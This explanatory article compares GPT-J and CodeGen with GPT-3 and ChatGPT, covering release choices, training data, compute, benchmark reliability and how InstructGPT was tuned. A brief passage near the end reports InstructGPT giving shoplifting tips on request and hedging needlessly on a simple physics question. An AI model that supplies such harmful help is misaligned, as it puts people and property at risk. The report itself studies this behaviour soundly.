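# GPT-J and CodeGen compared with GPT-3 and ChatGPT: instruction following, accuracy, code quality and access

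## The models and the two ways they were released

GPT-J and CodeGen are language models that anyone can download and run. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J in 2021, and the software company Salesforce released CodeGen in 2022. Most people compared them with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI does not offer for download. Instead, users send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back.

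Open-weight models are models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can be downloaded. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private. People use a proprietary model through a product such as the ChatGPT website, and programs use it through an API, a paid interface that sends text to the developer's servers and returns the output. Between 2021 and 2023, the best open-weight models performed worse than the ones OpenAI sold this way, and the reasons are harder to separate than they appear from the test scores.

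### What a language model does

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The model assigns each token a probability of coming next, given the text so far. Software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until it has a paragraph or a program.

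The probabilities depend on the model's weights, more commonly called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Training compares the model's prediction at every position in a very large body of text with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. GPT-J's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 6,053,381,344 parameters and 402 billion tokens of training. The developers also warn there never to depend on GPT-J for facts, because the most likely next token is often not the accurate one.

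A model with only this training is a base model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed how much a large base model can do if the user sets up the right pattern. For example, if a prompt contains a few dozen English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the most likely continuation is a French translation. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 such examples, without changing its parameters.

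GPT-3 may continue a bare request with similar text instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) shows GPT-3's response to a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The output was four more requests of the same sort, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting how the text would continue on a random webpage. On such a page, the request could easily be part of a list of exercises.

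InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to carry out requests, answered the same prompt with a short explanation about people going to the moon and sending back pictures. This further training, called instruction tuning, can use example requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers can add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. GPT-J was released without supervised fine-tuning or RLHF.

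### The releases from 2020 to 2022

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | How outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | June 2020 (API) | 175 billion, plus smaller sizes | API, at first only for approved applicants |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Download, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Codex | OpenAI | July 2021 (paper) | up to 12 billion | GitHub Copilot and the API |
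| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Download |
| CodeGen | Salesforce | March 2022 | up to 16.1 billion | Download |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | not published | Free website, later also the API |

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, starting at 125 million parameters, though "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed the technology to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, so the API was not quite the only way to access it.

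Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built GPT-J on computing power donated by Google, and InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* reports that training took about five weeks. Komatsuzaki told one user that any hardware with slightly more than 12 gigabytes of memory could in principle run the model. This figure works out to about two bytes per parameter. At that rate, GPT-3 would need about 350 gigabytes.

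Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, created Codex by further training GPT models on public code from GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. Descendants of these models powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Salesforce trained CodeGen, its open-weight counterpart to Codex, on ordinary text as well as programs. GPT-NeoX-20B was a general model like GPT-J. EleutherAI called it a research object and, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-3 alternative*, advised against putting it into production without careful testing.

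### OpenAI's product names

Studies from these years often test a product with a name like text-davinci-002 and call it GPT-3, so the name "GPT-3" doesn't reliably show which model was tested.

OpenAI sold the GPT-3 base models as ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, and did not at first disclose their sizes. EleutherAI estimated the sizes by comparing the four models' test results with those Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 models of known size. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, curie and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had the same error measure, 4.00. EleutherAI matched ada to the 350-million-parameter model, babbage to the 1.3-billion and davinci to the 175-billion. OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, since withdrawn, which gave nearly the same figures for the three larger ones. Even so, a user in *Model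 index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, cited a research paper's figure of 13 billion for curie, about twice the real size.

The instruction-tuned models are more confusing. A Chinese copy of the index on cfanz.cn preserves their line of descent:

- text-davinci-001 is an instruction-tuned model from the GPT-3 generation.
- code-davinci-002 is a newer base model, suited to completing code, and it belongs to what OpenAI calls the GPT-3.5 series.
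- text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002 after supervised fine-tuning, on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that raters gave full marks.
- text-davinci-003 improves on text-davinci-002 and adds reinforcement learning.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 improves on text-davinci-003 and is optimised for chat.

OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022). A researcher who moves from davinci to text-davinci-002 therefore changes both the pretraining and the tuning, and cannot credit the whole improvement to either. Outsiders could not have known this until the index appeared. When text-davinci-003 came out, in the same week as ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) still introduced it as a new member of the GPT-3 family. The index also lists no close match on the API for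 the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT in OpenAI's research paper, so results for that model do not carry over directly to any model customers could buy. The later davinci-002 is a different model from both text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. OpenAI says it replaces the old curie and davinci base models and has no instruction training.

Of the four model names, "ChatGPT" is the least tied to a single version. OpenAI (2022) launched it as a free research preview, fine-tuned from a GPT-3.5 model, and said it planned regular updates. In the API, the ChatGPT model is called gpt-3.5-turbo, and the suffix 0301 marks the version of 1 March 2023. In a study, "ChatGPT" means whichever version OpenAI was serving when the researchers ran their tests. In contrast, anyone who kept the 2021 GPT-J file can still run the same model.

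### Open weights and open source

News reports called GPT-J "open source", a phrase people now use for almost any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that labs typically release only the weights, so "open weight" is the more accurate term.

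GPT-J's release went well beyond that minimum. Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax*, a copy of the project's repository page, has links to the finished weights and partially trained checkpoints, alongside the training code. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The training text was the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled and published. An outsider could in principle have repeated the training run or checked whether a given passage was in the data. Salesforce published the weights and training library for CodeGen.

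Few developers are as open now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full release is still possible. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. But a typical open-weight model of 2026 is less open than GPT-J was in 2021, in that outsiders can't check what went into it.

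### Why the developers chose as they did

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in stages during 2019, publishing the full model after it saw no significant misuse. For GPT-3, it sold access through an API instead. In its launch post for the API, OpenAI (2020) wrote that the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It argued that the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, and that an API would make the models available to smaller ones. It also wanted to be able to respond to misuse such as spam or harassment by cutting off a customer's access, which it could not do once people had downloaded the weights.

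The argument about wider access was weak at first. The API opened as a private beta, and OpenAI said that tens of thousands of people had applied to an academic programme that was starting with a very limited number of researchers. The misuse argument has held up better. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI did not report whether the same groups then turned to open-weight models, so its account does not show how much harm the policy prevented. Björkegren also records a less flattering interpretation from observers who noticed that the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful.

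EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In a statement to the US Senate, EleutherAI's Stella Biderman said its founders thought that withholding GPT-3 stifled innovation, and specifically research into the technology's capabilities, limitations and biases. The group's fullest defence of releasing models, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, argues that some safety research requires access to the weights, above all interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It says researchers without much money should be able to do this work while models are still too weak to be catastrophic. It also argues that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that the method was simple and worked. In its view, anyone with money could then follow that method, and keeping weights secret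 would inconvenience researchers more than it would stop bad actors.

EleutherAI would not have released a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

The post supports its claim about replication by listing several well-funded organisations that were already building very large models. There is less evidence for its further claim that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, "just about anyone can". A year after the API opened, the volunteers had reached 6 billion parameters, and in February 2022 they reached 20 billion, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments but gave the group credit for publishing them. Google, which had supplied some of the computing power, had offered no explanation of its own.

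Salesforce's researchers wanted CodeGen to make large code-writing models available to more people. They argued that few groups had the computing power and data to train such models, which kept the technology out of most people's reach.

OpenAI has since partly returned to releasing model weights. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technologies, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later released the open-weight gpt-oss models, but it still withholds the weights of its flagship models.

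### Why the scores are hard to compare

GPT-J and ChatGPT differ in nearly every way. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, while OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's size. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on the Pile, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on an undisclosed mix of text and code. Only ChatGPT went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It also came out about seventeen months later, after further progress in the field. If ChatGPT scores 30 points higher on a test, we cannot tell from the score which of these differences was responsible.

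A model's training data and tuning can matter more than its size, as two results from OpenAI's own researchers show. Chen and colleagues gave a set of 164 Python problems to several models. GPT-J solved 11.4% of them on the first try, while GPT models of about the same size or twice as large solved almost none, probably because 8% of GPT-J's training data, the Pile, is code from GitHub. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, solved 13.2%. In the second result, people hired by OpenAI to rate answers preferred those of a tuned InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

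A fair comparison would change only one variable. The closest available match for GPT-J is curie, a base model of about 6.7 billion parameters with the same broad design, but even these two models differ in their training data.

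## How pretraining compares: data, computing power and size

GPT-J and GPT-3 both learned by predicting the next token. This stage is called pretraining because further training can follow it. The two models differ in their training text, size and amount of training. Neither GPT-J nor the original GPT-3 had any instruction tuning, so it can't explain differences between them.

Pretraining lowers the average loss per token. Test results often report this loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or computing power. With ample data, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network, such as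 its depth or width, made little difference. GPT-J's design differs from GPT-3's in a few details, but this result suggests looking first at scale and data to explain their scores.

### The Pile and GPT-3's training data

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 sources into the Pile, a dataset of 825 GiB, or about 886 gigabytes. They repeated the sources they thought best, so one pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times but ordinary web pages only once. With repeats, a pass covers 1,254 GiB, or about 395 billion tokens at their measured rate of 0.293 tokens per byte. GPT-J trained on 402 billion tokens, which is roughly one pass.

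OpenAI described GPT-3's data but did not release it. Brown and colleagues listed five sources, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. Grouping both datasets by type of text shows how different they are:

| Type of text | Share of the Pile | Share of GPT-3's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 28% | 82% |
| Books | 15% | 16% |
| Wikipedia | 1.5% | 3% |
| Academic papers, court opinions, patents | 37% | no separate source |
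| Code and question-and-answer sites | 13% | no separate source |
| Subtitles, chat logs, mathematics problems, emails and other | 6% | no separate source |

(GPT-3's shares add up to 101% because OpenAI rounded them.)

Most of GPT-3's web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of it down to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled text it already considered good. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, which Brown and colleagues describe only as "internet-based". According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI had not released either collection.

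The Pile's largest book collection, Books3, is a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) describes it as around 200,000 pirated books, most of them recent enough to be under copyright. Outsiders could find this problem because EleutherAI published its data, but they cannot check GPT-3's books for it.

Gao and colleagues also tested their mix by training models of GPT-2's size on the Pile, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The models trained on the Pile were better at predicting every part of the Pile, as expected, and also did better on separate tests. However, OpenAI had filtered its web text in its own way and added other sources, so the experiment does not show that the Pile was better than GPT-3's data.

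### How much computing power each model took

A standard formula estimates the computing power that went into a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4*N*. The total is 6*N* per token, or 6*ND* for all the training tokens. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues estimate is usually less than 10% of the total for models like these.

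Training GPT-J took an estimated 1.5 × 10²² operations (6 × 6.05 billion parameters × 402 billion tokens). The largest GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens), roughly twenty times as many. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each for EleutherAI's larger model, which puts its operation count between the other two.

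| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 45 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-J | 6.05 billion | 402 billion | 66 | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 | 5.7 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 175B had 29 times as many parameters as GPT-J but trained on fewer tokens. This turned out to be a poor use of computing power. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) calculated that Gopher, a very large model of the time, should have been a quarter of its size and trained on four times as much text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher.

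Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives, along with C ≈ 6ND. By this rule, the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3 would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The rule does not seem to depend much on the dataset, since *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that 20 tokens per parameter was also close to the best ratio on the Pile.

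GPT-J was trained on more than three times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. This may still have been reasonable, because the rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget and doesn't account for the computing power needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model.

### GPT-J's scores beside GPT-3's

GPT-J's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, compares it with other models on four tests. The models saw no worked examples in the prompt. These are the rows that matter most here, with the percentage of correct answers:

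| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 69.7 | 66.1 | 65.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3 13B | 72.5 | 70.9 | 67.9 | 78.5 |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 81.0 |

LAMBADA, the last-word test, uses passages whose last word can't be guessed from the final sentence alone. HellaSwag asks for the best of four endings to a story or a set of instructions, with wrong endings selected to fool language models but not people, who get 95.6% right. WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. On these multiple-choice tests, software calculates the probability a base model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, rather than having the model pick a letter.

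GPT-J performed about as well as GPT-3 6.7B, the GPT-3 model closest to it in size. It scored slightly lower on three of the tests and slightly higher on WinoGrande, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them. GPT-J was trained with about a fifth more computing power, so EleutherAI got no better performance per operation than OpenAI had a year earlier. GPT-3 175B performed much better than both. On LAMBADA, GPT-J's perplexity was 3.99 and GPT-3 175B's was 3.00, which means they typically gave the right word a probability of 25% and 33%, respectively.

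### A test of knowledge

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. People without special training, recruited online, got 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 90%.

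EleutherAI (2022) ran the test on its own models and OpenAI's when it announced GPT-NeoX-20B. Without worked examples, curie scored 27.2%, GPT-J 27.6%, GPT-NeoX-20B 29.0% and davinci, the largest GPT-3, 33.4%. Davinci did about as well as the untrained people, while the other three scored within four points of guessing.

The smaller models had learned more facts than these scores suggest. On TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without offering answer choices, the models were much further apart. Black and colleagues measured 17.0% for GPT-J, 19.6% for curie, 25.9% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 40.9% for davinci. The multiple-choice test was too hard, or too unfamiliar in format, to separate weak models from one another. On both tests, GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher than the 6-billion-parameter models, and davinci scored higher still.

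### How far to trust the scores

GPT-J scores 66.1% on HellaSwag on its model card but 51.8% in Black and colleagues' paper, although EleutherAI ran both tests with its own software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. This is probably because the card's figures include a correction for the length of the endings and the paper's do not. A long ending contains more tokens, so its total probability is usually lower than a short one's. OpenAI corrected for this by averaging over tokens. The choice of scoring method also affects Davinci's lead over GPT-J, which is 12 points on the card and 7 in the paper.

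Results can differ even more between research groups. Brown and colleagues reported 64.3% for GPT-3 on TriviaQA without examples, 23 points higher than EleutherAI measured for davinci. On the knowledge test, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 37.7% for the largest GPT-3 without examples and 43.9% with five, while EleutherAI measured 33.4%.

*Task Contamination* (2023), a study by outside researchers, tested GPT-J and davinci on a range of tasks, giving both models worked examples. On COPA, where the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, davinci scored 47% and GPT-J 45%. Always choosing the same answer would have scored 55%. OpenAI had reported about 93% for GPT-3 on the same task. Scores from different groups are therefore comparable only if the groups used the same prompts and scoring.

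The model card mixes sources in this way. EleutherAI tested GPT-J itself and copied the figures for GPT-3 6.7B, 13B and 175B from OpenAI. It had a reason to want GPT-J to look good, but it also ran OpenAI's models through the API and measured 74.8% for davinci on LAMBADA and 78.1% on HellaSwag. Both scores are within 1.5 points of OpenAI's own figures, so the copied numbers are a reasonable comparison for these two tests. EleutherAI's announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B is less reliable. It gives GPT-J 36.5% on HellaSwag, but the later paper lists that score for a different test, so someone seems to have mixed up the rows.

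Some test questions may also have been in the training data. OpenAI tried to remove them from GPT-3's data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues then searched for overlaps and found them in 43% of LAMBADA's examples and about 2% of HellaSwag's. When they counted only the examples without overlap, GPT-3's scores fell by less than a point on both tests and by three points on PIQA. EleutherAI did not remove test questions from the Pile, and the model card reports no similar check for GPT-J.

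### How much of the gap was scale

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of data, so the gap between GPT-3 6.7B and GPT-3 175B comes almost entirely from size and the computing power that goes with it. GPT-J trailed GPT-3 175B by 6.5 points on LAMBADA and 12.8 on HellaSwag. GPT-3 6.7B trailed it by 5.9 and 11.5 points, about nine-tenths as much on each test. The remaining tenth of GPT-J's deficit could come from the data, the scoring or chance.

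At Meta, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022, *OPT*) trained a model with 175 billion parameters, which they planned to share with researchers, and judged it comparable to GPT-3. If they were right, another company could reach GPT-3's level without OpenAI's data or any secret method, provided it could pay for the training.

But parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Chinchilla had less than half as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained with roughly twice the computing power, and it scored 67.6% on the knowledge test, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. Formulas for the loss also cannot show precisely how much of the gap comes from size and how much from data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the best-known formula, from the Chinchilla work, and found that its predictions got worse the further it extrapolated from small training runs to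 large ones.

Data mattered more for some skills than for others. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 24% of two-digit additions right, while curie, a model of about the same size, got 2.5%. GPT-NeoX-20B got 68% of two-digit subtractions right, compared with 58% for davinci, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Black and colleagues suspect that the higher scores come from the equations in the Pile. They warn that the scores may not reflect better reasoning, since other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appear most often in its training data.

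Training on the Pile may have lowered scores on other tests. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 53.5% on HellaSwag, below the 55.4% of a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's FairSeq series. GPT-NeoX-20B's developers called the shortfall "largely inexplicable" and considered training data the "biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison with GPT-3. On general language tests, though, GPT-J matched GPT-3 6.7B, so differences in training data can explain little of the gap between the base models. Most of that gap came from OpenAI's much larger training run.

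## How OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions

Neither GPT-J nor the original GPT-3 followed instructions reliably. OpenAI fixed this in its own models with a second stage of training that used far less compute than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the method, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

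One of the researchers' prompts asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, which breaks off after the cook sprinkles cheese on top. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe, baking the dish uncovered for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT, at the same size, wrote a shopping list, though it began with the baking instruction, listed cheese twice and included amounts that weren't in the recipe, such as a pound of beef. The researchers chose this prompt to help show a range of tasks, but did not select among the outputs.

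### Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI first needed examples of instructions, which customers seldom sent to GPT-3. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors had to pass a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. They wrote the first prompts themselves, basing some on the uses people had described when applying for API access.

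OpenAI trained an early model on this material and put it on the API in January 2021. The company then collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Customers used about 46% of these prompts to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% to ask a general question and 11% to get ideas.

For supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote a good answer to each prompt. OpenAI then continued training GPT-3 on the prompts and answers, going through this small dataset 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, but people still preferred the output of later versions.

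| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Contractors 11,295, customers 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Contractors 6,623, customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

The demonstrations are less varied than the first row suggests, because OpenAI made several training examples from a single instruction by changing the worked examples that came with it.

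### The reward model

A demonstration gives the model one good answer to copy, but no information about which of its own answers are better than others. To get that information, OpenAI showed contractors between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and asked them to rank the outputs from best to worst. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The reward model is itself a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer. Its loss is:

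loss(θ) = −(1 / (K choose 2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

- *x* is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other answer in the pair.
- r_θ(x, y) is the reward for answer *y*, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.
- E[ ] is the average over all the comparisons the contractors made.
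- *K* is the number of answers in a ranking, and (K choose 2) is the number of pairs they form, *K*(*K* − 1)/2. Four answers form 6 pairs and nine form 36. Dividing by this number stops a long ranking from counting for more than a short one.

Suppose a contractor prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. The loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises A's reward and lowers B's in both cases, but by more in the second.

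The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations received an average reward of 0.

The reward model's quality is limited by the judgments it learns from, and contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The model predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings it had trained on and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose rankings it had not seen.

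### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

In the last step, the model learns from its own answers. OpenAI's software drew a customer's prompt at random, had the model answer it and scored the answer with the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happened about 256,000 times, or roughly eight times per prompt. The training maximises:

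objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x) ]

- φ stands for the parameters of the model in training.
- π_RL(y | x) is the probability that this model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*.
- π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model, from which this step started, gives to the same answer.
- β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. OpenAI set it to 0.02.
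- The first average covers customers' prompts and the model's answers to them. In the second, *x* is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ, set to 27.8, is the weight on continuing to predict such text well.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like. A model that maximised the reward alone could write text that scores highly but that people dislike. With β at 0.02, one extra point of reward outweighs the penalty as long as the logarithm of the probability ratio stays below 50. In a 100-token answer, the model could make each token about 1.6 times as likely as before. OpenAI also tried no penalty and a β of 2, and people rated the results poorly in both cases.

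This training took little computing power compared with pretraining. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day) and the reinforcement learning version used 60, about a third of what it took to pretrain GPT-J. Pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640. OpenAI suggested that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts.

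### Which answers people preferred

To test the models, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Most of the judges had also supplied training data. These are the results for models with 175 billion parameters:

| InstructGPT compared with | How often judges preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that helps it follow instructions | 71% |
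| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The helpful prompt in the second row came from a small contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The prompt closed a good part of the gap without any further training, which supports the idea that GPT-3 already had many of the needed abilities.

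Judges preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the helpful prompt. This doesn't mean the small model was more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending, it scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%, both without worked examples. Customers mostly wanted a usable response to a request, so a small model that attempted the task was more useful to them than a large one that continued the text in some other direction.

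Supervised fine-tuning produced a large part of the gain before any RLHF. The models tuned on FLAN and T0 won 30% and 27% of comparisons with the supervised model, and plain GPT-3 was rated lower than either. The supervised model would therefore probably have beaten plain GPT-3 at least 70% of the time. RLHF then produced a model that beat the supervised one 73% of the time. On these figures the two stages contributed similar amounts, but supervised fine-tuning used about a twelfth as much computation and needed no reward model. With good demonstrations, anyone tuning an open-weight model could get much of the benefit from supervised fine-tuning alone.

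The demonstrations were harder to get. The FLAN and T0 datasets were public, but they consist largely of tasks that software can grade, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI knew this because it ran the API and could see the prompts.

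The preference for InstructGPT is unlikely to be an artefact of the particular judges or prompts. The judges might have favoured a model trained on their own tastes, but the researchers found that a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These contractors did, however, come from the same two companies as the original judges. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

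### Whose preferences the models learned

The preferences were still those of a small group. In a survey that 19 contractors answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Almost all the data was in English. For most comparisons, OpenAI paid for only one contractor's judgment, so the data usually didn't record disagreements. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

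Some of InstructGPT's habits probably come from these instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density before giving the likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

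OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness first when judging the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. As a result, the models usually did what users asked even when it was harmful. This makes a model that follows instructions well easier to misuse. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave tips, while GPT-3 only produced more questions like it.

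### Losses on standard tests

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP also contains questions about a passage, but answering them requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. The translation score measures overlap with a human translation.

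| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF, γ = 0 | RLHF, γ = 27.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI reduced these performance losses with the last term of the objective, which mixes pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This removed the loss on SQuAD 2.0 and most of the loss on DROP and translation, and judges liked the answers about as much as before, but training took twice as long. Strengthening the drift penalty instead, by raising β to 100 times its usual value, did not remove the losses and sharply reduced the reward.

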